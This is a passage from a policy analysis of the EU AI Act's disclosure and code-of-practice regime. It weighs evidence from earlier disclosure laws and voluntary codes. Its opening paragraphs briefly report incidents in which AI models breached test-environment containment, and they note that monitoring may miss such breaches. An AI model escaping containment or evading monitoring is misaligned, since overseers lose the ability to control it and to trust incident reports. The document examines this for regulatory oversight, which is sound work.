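The Code is only partly useful for assessing the incidents themselves. Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so the Office can ask OpenAI and Anthropic for the section of their frameworks that covers it. The Office can also check whether they set measurable risk tiers, what they told it about their models before release, and how soon they reported the incidents. But the Code doesn't specify how secure a test environment has to be, because it lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

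### Relying on developers' own statements

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three research and campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell criticise the system for basing its most demanding duties on developers' own statements. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these statements, for instance on training computation and evaluation results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

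For example, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic to list every time a model breached containment. A list would look complete to officials even if it left out a breach, which could happen because the company's monitoring missed it or because the company hid it to avoid embarrassment. Missed breaches are a greater danger if models are becoming harder to monitor.

Such a list could even delay an evaluation. The Office may evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient, so a detailed and plausible answer makes an evaluation harder to justify. But the Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk, even if the paperwork looks good.

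The critics' objection therefore concerns practice more than law. An evaluator with access like an employee's could compare a company's list of escapes with its incident records and the logs of its test environments. The Commission hadn't announced any such evaluation by early December 2026.

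## Evidence from disclosure laws in other industries

The AI Act's duties are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on how developers build and test models. Other disclosure laws are decades old, and economists have studied some of them closely. Six useful examples cover restaurant hygiene, drinking water, mine safety, carbon emissions, toxic releases and heart surgery.

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much conduct changed in a group that had to disclose, then subtract the change over the same period in a similar group that didn't. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a recession. The estimate is wrong if something else affected only one group at the same time, and several of the disputes below are about whether that happened.

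The laws differ in four features that also help to compare them with the AI Act:

- **A simple measure.** Readers can tell at a glance who is doing better.
- **Independent checking.** Someone other than the discloser measures or verifies the facts.
- **A reader able to act.** Whoever reads the disclosure can reward or punish the discloser.
- **Conduct that can change quickly.** The discloser can improve within months.

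These overlap with the five premises behind the argument for disclosure, but outsiders can assess them without knowing how a company makes decisions.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to have restaurants display their hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. A restaurant got an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Below 70, it displayed its numerical score instead of a letter. Some cities in the county took months to make display compulsory, and until then restaurants there could choose whether to show their grade.

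Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years before it introduced hygiene grade cards, so only the cards were new. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 and sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. They estimated that compulsory cards raised the average score by 4.4 points, or 5.3 per cent, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a restaurant's sales didn't respond to its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took 5.7 per cent more than before, those with a B took 0.7 per cent more, and those with a C took 1 per cent less. An A was worth nearly $15,000 a year in extra sales to an average restaurant.

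Higher scores could reflect lenient inspections rather than cleaner kitchens. After the grade cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking occasional violations to spare restaurants a B. They therefore looked at hospital admissions for illnesses that people usually catch from food, which fell by about 20 per cent relative to the rest of California.

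This finding became famous. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 per cent of the debates it identified. The finding also influenced the theory of disclosure. Fung and colleagues took Los Angeles as their model of a well-designed policy, and it was the success that even Ben-Shahar and Schneider conceded.

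Ho and colleagues didn't believe the finding after collecting hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports going back to 1964. The data showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. By 1998 the outbreak was fading across the region. In Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41 per cent that year, twice as much as in Los Angeles.

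They then ran a placebo test, applying the original model to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced the cards. The estimated effect was almost the same, though none of these counties had changed its grading policy. The table shows the results when the rest of Southern California is the comparison group instead. The figures are changes in the logarithm of hospital admissions, so −0.19 is a fall of about 17 per cent.

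| Admissions for | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The estimated effect of grading is the first difference minus the second. Ho and colleagues put it at 0.02 before rounding, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

On the same data, the original model gives −0.28 because it assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed a single trend outside Los Angeles. But one fell while the other rose, so the model used an average that fitted neither. With the whole of California as the comparison group, correcting this mistake shrank the estimated effect of compulsory cards from −0.31 to −0.20 but didn't eliminate it. The effect became statistically insignificant once Ho and colleagues also reduced the influence of the outbreak. In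 one analysis, they compared Los Angeles only with counties that had also been through the outbreak. In another, they kept the whole of California but added campylobacter, another common foodborne infection, to the illnesses they counted.

In a published reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but found that it held when compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and admissions had been falling since 1994. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, yet the supposed effect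 appeared across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998. The outbreak is a much better explanation.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the results on scores and sales. The Los Angeles case is therefore still good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade and that restaurants then try to get a better one, but no longer that fewer people fell ill.

Later work on restaurants is mixed. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that found a health benefit there, and reports that 35 per cent more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. In San Francisco, *Digitizing Disclosure* found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12 per cent for restaurants with low scores. A prominent alert cut them by a further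 9 per cent and made a restaurant less likely to earn a second alert. But Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge*, which drew on over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, had found serious problems with how grading works in practice. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary, grades in San Diego became inflated and inspectors in New York scored inconsistently.

### Drinking-water reports

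Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report that lists the contaminants they found and any drinking-water standards they broke. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail it to every household, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods.

*The impacts of the "right to know"*, a 2008 study by Bennear and Olmstead, used this size threshold to test whether the reports reduced violations. It covered 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers that had to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. These large suppliers had previously broken a rule about once every two years, so the reduction amounts to roughly one fewer violation per supplier every five to seven years. Bennear and Olmstead's own summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, adds that the more serious health violations fell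 by 40 to 57 per cent.

A national follow-up reached a similar figure using a different method. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, followed 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They matched suppliers with more than 500 customers, which had to publish their reports, with similar smaller ones, which only had to provide them on request. Publication reduced health-related violations by 0.039 per supplier per year, or about 33 per cent. Across the roughly 21,000 suppliers that had to publish, that is about 800 fewer violations a year. The effect appeared immediately and lasted through all four years of data after publication began.

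The two studies agree more on the size of the effect than on its cause. In Massachusetts, the improvement came from suppliers that had to mail their reports. Nationally, mailing had no consistent effect beyond that of publication, and Baker and colleagues concluded that disclosure itself mattered more than the method. However, they could no longer detect an effect when they excluded suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and controlled flexibly for size.

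A more basic problem is that fewer recorded violations need not mean cleaner water. American government auditors estimated that states reported only 76 per cent of health violations to the national database. Suppliers can also influence the count. Under the main rule on bacteria, a large supplier commits a violation when more than 5 per cent of a month's samples test positive. Three positives out of 50 samples is a violation, but the supplier can avoid it by taking 11 more clean samples, because three out of 61 is under 5 per cent. *Sampling out*, by Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe, found that Massachusetts suppliers took extra samples strategically, and that those with the most to gain were the most likely to do so.

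Disinfecting water more heavily kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer, so a supplier could swap a violation that alarms customers for one they barely notice. Baker and colleagues also tested for this and found no sign of it, but violations for by-products were so rare that the test might have missed it.

The reports' effect is puzzling because customers could do so little in response. They can't switch to another supplier, and hardly any piped water is for drinking, so a household that buys bottled water still uses almost as much piped water. In 2008 Bennear and Olmstead suspected that political pressure explained the effect. They thought suppliers were unlikely to have learned anything from the reports, since they were already telling the state about their violations. If complaints were driving the change, one might expect suppliers to respond more strongly where residents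 were richer or voted Democratic. The national study found no such pattern, so Baker and colleagues think it more likely that staff learned how to prevent violations. Neither study tested the explanations directly, and the data on residents covered whole counties, which could hide differences between suppliers. But the Transparency Policy Project found that the reports had improved little in scope, quality or use, which would fit an effect that doesn't depend on many people reading them.

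### Putting known facts in front of investors

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mainly a financial regulation law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, to include safety records in their financial reports. They must also file separately whenever a mine receives an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach. The mine-safety regulator already published the same records on its website, so the law let researchers measure the effect of bringing public information to a new audience.

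Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports under the Dodd-Frank Act with mines whose owners didn't. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that safety citations fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* notes that the study covered 151 registered owners and counted citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections couldn't explain the fall in citations. The citations are also a check on the injury figures, because mines report their own injuries and could hide some, while government inspectors issue the citations.

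The main difficulty is that an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people three months before the law passed, and disasters make other mines more careful. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates in the same state fell by 18 to 80 per cent in the second year after a disaster. The comparison with other mines removes this effect only if both groups reacted equally to the explosion, and large registered companies may have reacted more.

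Investors' behaviour strengthens the case that disclosure improved mine safety. When a company reported an imminent danger order to the SEC, mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. The median share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Mines that had to disclose became 0.9 per cent less productive, which suggests that their owners spent money on safety rather than just changing what they recorded.

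Since 2013, British companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with other European ones, using emissions from plants in the EU's carbon-trading system. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Accredited verifiers check emissions under the trading system, so the companies couldn't easily have produced this fall by adjusting their estimates.

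But Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for electricity generation in 2013. This gave some of the same companies another reason to cut emissions that year, so it is hard to separate the effect of disclosure completely from that of the carbon price.

### Better figures without better conduct

The Toxics Release Inventory is probably the best-known American disclosure law. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s.

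This evidence is weaker than it looks because the inventory began with the law, so there are no earlier figures for comparison, and other pollution rules became stricter in the same period. Factories may also estimate their releases instead of measuring them, which allowed the "paper reductions" that Fung and colleagues describe.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported falls in emissions didn't always appear in the readings. It also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*) in many natural collections of figures, so about 30 per cent start with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. People who invent or guess numbers rarely reproduce this pattern.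 The monitor readings followed it, but the factories' reports for lead and nitric acid didn't.

An unusual pattern of digits doesn't prove fraud, since honest rounding can cause one too. Monitors also pick up pollution from sources that don't have to report. Still, the two tests together are a reason not to assume that pollution fell as much as reported releases did.

The figures in surgeons' report cards were mostly accurate, but surgeons' conduct got worse. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart-bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjustment can't capture everything a surgeon notices. Suppose a surgeon has 90 patients with a 1 per cent risk of dying and ten with a 20 per cent risk, and the formula assigns them all the same risk. Operating on all of them gives an expected death rate of 2.9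 per cent. Turning away the ten reduces it to 1 per cent without any improvement in surgery.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* by comparing older heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. They followed heart attack patients, including those who did not have surgery, because surgeons might have been choosing whom to operate on. Providers did avoid sicker patients. The report cards also improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but on balance they raised costs and worsened health outcomes, especially for the sickest. Ho and colleagues summarise the effect as a reduction in social welfare.

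The study covers only the first few years of the cards, so its conclusion is limited to the short run. Better risk adjustment could later have reduced the incentive to turn people away. The study is still evidence that publishing an accurate, widely read number can make things worse if there is an easier way to improve the number than doing the job better.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Simple measure | Independent checking | Reader able to act | Quick to change | Result |
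|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Yes, a letter | Yes, by sometimes lenient inspectors | Yes, diners | Yes | Scores up 5.3%, no reliable effect on illness |
| Water reports | Partly, violations within a longer report | Partly, suppliers take the samples | Hardly, customers can't switch | Partly, some fixes need new equipment | Violations down by about a third |
| Mine-safety records | Yes, counts of citations and injuries | Yes for citations, less for injuries | Yes, investors | Partly | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% |
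| UK carbon reports | Yes, tonnes | Yes, for plants in the trading system | Yes, investors | Partly | Emissions down about 8% |
| Toxic releases | Partly, pounds of many chemicals | No | Partly, campaigners and investors | Partly | Reported releases down by nearly half, real change unclear |
| Surgeons' report cards | Yes, a death rate | Mostly, states calculate the rates | Partly, patients and referring doctors | Skill slowly, choice of patients at once | Worse outcomes for the sickest |

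The restaurant grades have all four features, but the evidence that they improved health is weaker than the evidence that the water reports reduced violations. Having more of the features therefore doesn't guarantee a better result.

The strength of this evidence depends most on whether someone independent checked the data. The mine and carbon studies are fairly convincing because inspectors and verifiers produced much of their data. For toxic releases, researchers had to use air monitor readings and the first digits of reported figures to check whether the improvement was real.

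Water customers could do little, so disclosure seems to depend less on powerful readers than the theory suggests. But none of these three cases shows what disclosure achieves by itself. Water suppliers and mines also had to comply with detailed rules on conduct, and the new reports showed who had broken them. Bennear and Olmstead conclude that disclosure by water suppliers "complements, but does not supplant" existing regulation. The British power stations and factories already paid for their emissions under the trading system.

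The example of the surgeons shows that a quick change in conduct can be dangerous. The effect of a disclosure law depends on whether the quickest way to improve the disclosed figure also helps the people the law is meant to protect.

Six cases are too few to show how much each feature matters, and researchers chose to study them partly because good data existed. The measured effects of other disclosure laws are often smaller. Ho and colleagues cite research in which nursing-home report cards had a "minimal" effect on patients' choices and the effect of school grades on house prices faded over time.

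### Where the AI Act's disclosures fit

| Disclosure | Simple measure | Independent checking | Reader able to act | Quick to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary, for the public | No, mostly descriptions and wide ranges | Hardly, the AI Office checks the form but not the data | Partly, rightsholders can sue or block crawlers | Only for the next model |
| Information for companies building on the model | No, it need not include test results | Partly, customers can run their own tests | Yes, if a rival model is good enough | Partly, safeguards faster than the model itself |
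| Technical documentation and model reports, for the AI Office | Partly, some exact figures and test results | Possible, the Office can demand access to the model | Yes, through fines and restrictions | Partly, testing and security faster than capabilities |

The training-data summary most resembles the Toxics Release Inventory. Under both, companies report on themselves, and campaigners or lawyers are more likely than ordinary people to use the result. But American campaigners could rank factories by the pounds of a chemical they released, while the summaries contain little that anyone could rank. Most developers have also left out the details that rightsholders want. The closest equivalent to an air monitor for training data is a website's server log, which can show that a developer's crawler visited but not whether the developer trained on what it collected.

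Companies that build on a model are more like diners in Los Angeles, because they can switch to a competitor. Los Angeles County was already scoring kitchens before 1998, but restaurant sales responded only once customers could see the scores posted in the window. The Act doesn't give business customers a comparable score. They can partly make up for its absence by testing a model on their own work, which diners can't do with a kitchen, but they have little reason to test for dangers to other people.

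A single grade might not suit these customers anyway. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005), Leslie warns against applying the restaurant result to health insurers, because some people want the cheapest plan and others want the best care. He adds that insurers might adapt to whatever criteria the grade used, even if these weren't ideal for them. Both concerns also apply to AI models.

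None of the six cases closely resembles disclosure to the AI Office alone. The water and mine studies raise doubts about this part of the Act, which leaves most safety information about the most capable models with the regulator. In both industries, regulators already had the information before the new law, and conduct improved when customers or investors received it as well, so disclosure to the regulator alone had evidently left room for improvement.

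Confidentiality may do less harm for AI, because the AI Office has only a handful of leading developers to watch, whereas American water regulators oversee tens of thousands of suppliers and can't monitor each one closely. Some details, such as how a company protects its models from theft, would also be dangerous to publish. But publishing the number of serious incidents at an AI developer probably wouldn't help a saboteur, just as publishing injury counts doesn't.

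If Baker and colleagues are right that water suppliers improved because their staff learned from the reporting, documents that only regulators see could have the same effect inside an AI company. This effect is most plausible for developers that have never systematically recorded their tests or training data. A large developer that already keeps such records would learn less from filling in a form.

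The better results also come from industries with binding standards, so they are more relevant to models with systemic risk than to ordinary models. Developers of models with systemic risk have duties about their conduct as well as disclosure.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators set the drinking-water standards and decided how many points a restaurant should lose for a dirty kitchen. Under the Code, AI developers choose many of their own tests and the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Even an accurate report could therefore be hard to compare with a competitor's, or with the same developer's earlier reports if its thresholds have changed.

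The harms the Act addresses are also much harder to count. Bacteria in water and injuries in mines are common enough for researchers to detect a change of 10 or 30 per cent. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness are already harder to use. Los Angeles had 309 to 431 a year in Jin and Leslie's data, and when Ho and colleagues planned a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they found that such admissions varied too much from year to year to detect even a 20 per cent effect reliably. The Act's safety duties are meant to prevent disasters that may never have happened before. If none occurs in the next five years, that alone will not show whether the disclosures helped.

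Researchers could instead study developers' precautions, such as how long they test a model or how well they secure it. The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations separates developers with more duties from those with fewer, but comparing the two groups would isolate the effect of disclosure less well than the comparison of water suppliers did. Baker and colleagues had thousands of suppliers on each side of the line, and the larger suppliers only had to do one new thing, publish their reports. A developer that crosses the AI Act's threshold has to disclose more, test more and reduce risks at the same time, so even if its conduct clearly improved, a researcher couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from disclosure.

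## Evidence from earlier voluntary codes

The AI Act relies on a voluntary code as well as on disclosure, so the record of earlier voluntary codes matters as much as that of disclosure laws. Some codes have no law behind them, and a company that ignores them risks little more than embarrassment. With others, a government has said it may legislate if the code fails. The AI Code is tied to an existing duty, which binds developers whether or not they sign.

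The closest precedent is the EU's code on disinformation. It began under the threat of legislation and later became tied to a legal duty. Most of the large signatories stayed the same over that period.

### The first disinformation code

When the European Commission called for the Code of Practice on Disinformation in April 2018, it warned that it might regulate if the results were unsatisfactory. A working group of platforms and advertising associations wrote the code, while media representatives, academics and civil society could only advise. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed it in October 2018. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. The code had 15 commitments, on subjects such as political advertising, fake accounts and data for researchers, and each company chose which ones to accept.

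The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) credits the code with getting the main platforms to start labelling political ads in the EU and putting them in searchable public libraries before the European elections of May 2019. Facebook alone ran about 444,000 political ads in the EU between March and September 2019, worth some €31.5 million. *Cracking the Code* (Colliver, 2020), an evaluation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, also found progress mainly on political advertising. But Facebook, Google and Twitter had already opened similar libraries in the United States in 2018, so the code may only have brought them to Europe sooner.

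On most other subjects, the companies reported how much they had done. Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but that figure is worldwide, and the company would presumably have disabled most of them without a European code. The companies supplied no data on whether their new warnings and labels changed users' behavior.

The companies had promised to choose an outside organisation to review their annual reports but never managed to engage one, so nobody independent checked any of this on their behalf. The only sanction was expulsion, which depended on the signatories' willingness to expel a fellow member.

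### What the platforms reported after 2022

A revised code in 2022 dealt with many of these complaints. It had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and the large platforms had to report every six months on a common template, with figures for each member state. According to its preamble, the code was also intended to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The companies therefore knew when they signed that their promises might gain legal weight.

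Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, graded the first reports under the new code, 859 pages that five companies published in early 2023. Two coders assessed each section independently, and the lead authors settled disagreements. A grade of 1 is poor, 2 is adequate and 3 is good. The percentages in the table are shares of the measures that called for a description or for figures.

| Company | Description incomplete or missing | Figures incomplete or missing | Average grade |
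|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Some answers did not address the question. In its answer on media literacy, Instagram described a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time. Some figures are also hard to believe. TikTok reported that fake accounts made up 0.0067 per cent of its monthly active users, while Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5 per cent, roughly 750 times as high.

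The companies had also promised to develop "structural indicators" to measure how much disinformation circulates. These were due within nine months of signing, but the working group responsible had no workable proposal by then. Without them, readers could learn from the reports what platforms had done, but could not tell whether it had helped.

Mündges and Park graded the reports, so a company that did good work but described it badly would have scored poorly. In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Botan and Meyer (2025) tried to assess the companies' actions more directly. Reviewers at the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network, rated four companies on eight commitments for the first half of 2024, checking the companies' claims against outside sources where they could. Of the 32 ratings, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft got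 a low rating on all eight commitments, though Botan and Meyer accept that its services carry different risks.

The reviewers also surveyed 91 experts, who were sometimes more positive. The experts called Meta's support for research "excellent", while the reviewers rated its research commitments partial or low. Meta may have been doing more for researchers than its reports let anyone verify, or the experts who answered about Meta may have been the ones who had access to its data.

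### What fact-checkers got out of it

Under the code, platforms promised to cooperate with fact-checkers, use their work in platform services, and give them data. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) surveyed fact-checkers in 21 EU countries about what they received. Together they assessed 50 agreements, 36 of them with Facebook or Instagram and none with LinkedIn. They rated their overall experience with Meta and Google as good or fair, and with TikTok as poor. Their main complaint was that they rarely learned whether their work had led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people.

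Botan concludes that the cooperation is "more performative than substantive". That seems a little harsh given the ratings for Meta and Google, and fact-checkers have an interest in more access and money. The rating scale also leaves room for judgment, since Botan rates Google "partial" on two fact-checking commitments for which the 2025 report's overview had rated it "high". The complaint about feedback is stronger because it is specific and matches a gap in the platforms' own reports. A platform that was using fact-checks effectively could have refuted it by publishing the figures.

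Even where the partnerships worked, the code may have contributed little. Meta started its fact-checking programme in 2016, two years before the code's first version.

### Twitter leaves and the others promise less

Twitter left the EU's disinformation code in May 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, and nothing in the code could stop it. The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023) reports that Twitter had earlier been the only major platform to submit an incomplete report. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, warned that "obligations remain", referring to the Digital Services Act, which would soon apply to the largest platforms.

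The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for misleading verification badges, an inadequate library of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The voluntary code had also covered the last two subjects, and X still had legal obligations on them after leaving the code.

The other companies stayed in the code but cut their commitments. In January 2025, as the Commission prepared to recognise the code under the DSA, they submitted new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares these lists with those from 2022. The organisation is also a signatory, but its counts come from the companies' own documents. The table shows the totals by company.

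| Company | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change | Fact-checking measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (3 services) | 223 | 101 | −55% | Dropped entirely |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% | Kept in part, if competitors keep theirs |
| Google (3 services) | 216 | 155 | −28% | Dropped entirely |
| Meta (4 services) | 292 | 253 | −13% | Mostly kept, subject to review |
| Total | 845 | 581 | −31% | |

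Measures on fact-checking fell the most, by 64 per cent. All the platforms also dropped the commitment to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers seeking access to data.

The most obvious explanation is that the code was about to gain legal weight. Once the DSA recognised it, independent auditors would check every commitment each year, and a company with a bad finding would have a month to act on their recommendations. Microsoft's LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from several commitments. It also objected that terms like "media literacy" were too vague, though it had apparently accepted them when no audit was expected.

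There are other explanations. The lists came out on 22 January 2025, two days after a new American administration took office and two weeks after Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. Politics may well have made it easier to drop fact-checking, although Meta cut the least, which counts against this explanation. Google, Microsoft and TikTok also argued that they needed no measures on political advertising because they didn't allow it or, in Google's case, would soon stop allowing it in the EU.

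LinkedIn's other stated reason, that fact-checking measures were disproportionate to its risks, is weaker. In its own risk assessment, LinkedIn had rated the risk from election misinformation as "high" and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards.

The cuts did little harm where companies dropped promises they had never kept, but Google also dropped some that it had been keeping fairly well. EFCSN's *The moment of truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from a European network of fact-checkers, says some platforms ignored their commitments for years before officially abandoning them. Botan and Meyer's ratings partly support this. Microsoft had the worst ratings and cut the most, and the abandoned commitment on vetting researchers was among the least fulfilled. But Google left the fact-checking chapter, where it had earned two of its high ratings.

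TikTok's condition is a real example of an assurance game. The company will keep its remaining fact-checking commitments only as long as similar services do the same, and it has announced in advance that it may withdraw if Meta does.

### The code under the Digital Services Act

The disinformation code has been a code of conduct under the DSA since 1 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), it now serves as a benchmark for whether the largest platforms are reducing risks as the law requires. Joining remains voluntary, and an EU official quoted by Courthouse News admitted that if Meta wanted to leave, "we cannot force them to stay". The official also denied that signing creates a "presumption of innocence". The AI Code also lacks a presumption of conformity and lets signatories withdraw.

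Democracy Reporting International points out that the DSA now allows the Commission to consider a platform's unexplained refusal to join a code when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. A platform that rejects a measure should be able to show that its alternative works at least as well.

The first reports since the change came out in March 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) confirms that the company was still taking part. The annual audits should eventually provide better evidence than these reports, because the companies don't write the audits.

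The code's reports have at least been useful to outsiders. Democracy Reporting International found that they were the only source of figures on how many researchers applied for platform data and how many the platforms rejected. Formal risk assessments and audits under the DSA didn't include these figures.

The signatories had still not provided the structural indicators in February 2025, when the Commission and the member states' regulators asked for them again, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (2025). Outside researchers have since begun measuring disinformation. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in four countries in October 2025, and its results were consistent with those of the first round. They show no sign of a quick improvement,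 but October was only three months after the code changed status.

### The hate-speech code and its removal rates

Another EU code committed companies to something outsiders could measure. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025) describes how Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed in May 2016 to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and remove whatever was illegal. To check compliance, the Commission has outside organisations report posts for a few weeks and record how the platforms respond.

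In the first round, in late 2016, the companies removed 28 per cent of the reported content and reviewed 40 per cent of the reports within a day. The later figures in the table come from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) and, for 2025, from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026).

| Monitoring round | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
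|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| 2025 (revised method) | 57.7% | 60.6% |

The rise between 2016 and 2020 is one of the clearest improvements under any of these codes. Some of it was probably due to a 2017 German law that threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million for systematically failing to deal with illegal content. The companies built up their review teams with both the code and the law in mind, so the monitoring can't separate their effects.

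The companies kept their commitment even as their performance later declined, because they had agreed only to review "the majority" of reports within 24 hours. A platform could fall from 90 to 64 per cent and still comply, so the target gave companies little incentive to stay at 90 per cent.

The removal rate also has no fixed correct level, because some reported posts may be lawful. If monitors report 100 posts and 70 are illegal, a platform that removes only those 70 scores lower than one that removes all 100, including the 30 lawful posts. In the 2025 round, every platform covered except X classified a significant share of the cases as disputed or as errors, often because the monitors had used the wrong reporting channel, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). TikTok received 362 notices and counted only 241 as valid.

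The monitors may also get better service than the public. TikTok removed 83.8 per cent of the content reported through special channels for designated organisations, but 67.7 per cent of the content reported through ordinary channels. The designated organisations might send better reports, but an average over both channels probably overstates what an ordinary user can expect. None of these figures measures how much hate speech people see, since a platform can handle reports quickly while the amount of hate speech on it grows.

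### Carmakers and carbon dioxide

Unlike the disinformation code, the European carmakers' agreement of 1998 set a single numerical target with a deadline. The manufacturers' association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission monitored progress and had made clear that it would propose a law if the industry missed its targets.

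The industry did fail, cutting average emissions from new cars sold in the EU by 32 grams instead of the promised 46, to about 154 grams in 2008. The Commission had expected this and announced in early 2007 that it would legislate. The resulting regulation, adopted in 2009, set a target of 130 grams for 2015, with fines for each gram over the limit on every car sold. The average in 2015 was about 120 grams, below the target.

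Average emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year under the agreement and by nearly 5 grams a year between 2008 and 2015. Fuel prices, the financial crisis and national car taxes also affected what people bought, so the regulation can't explain the whole difference, but the pattern suggests that the fines mattered.

These figures come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared them with fuel use on the road and found that the gap grew from under 10 per cent in 2001 to about 40 per cent in 2015. Official emissions fell by 30 per cent in that period, from about 170 to 120 grams, but after correcting for the gap they fell by less than 10 per cent, from roughly 185 to 168. The law got manufacturers to meet the target, but much of the improvement was in how cars performed in the test.

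### Responsible Care

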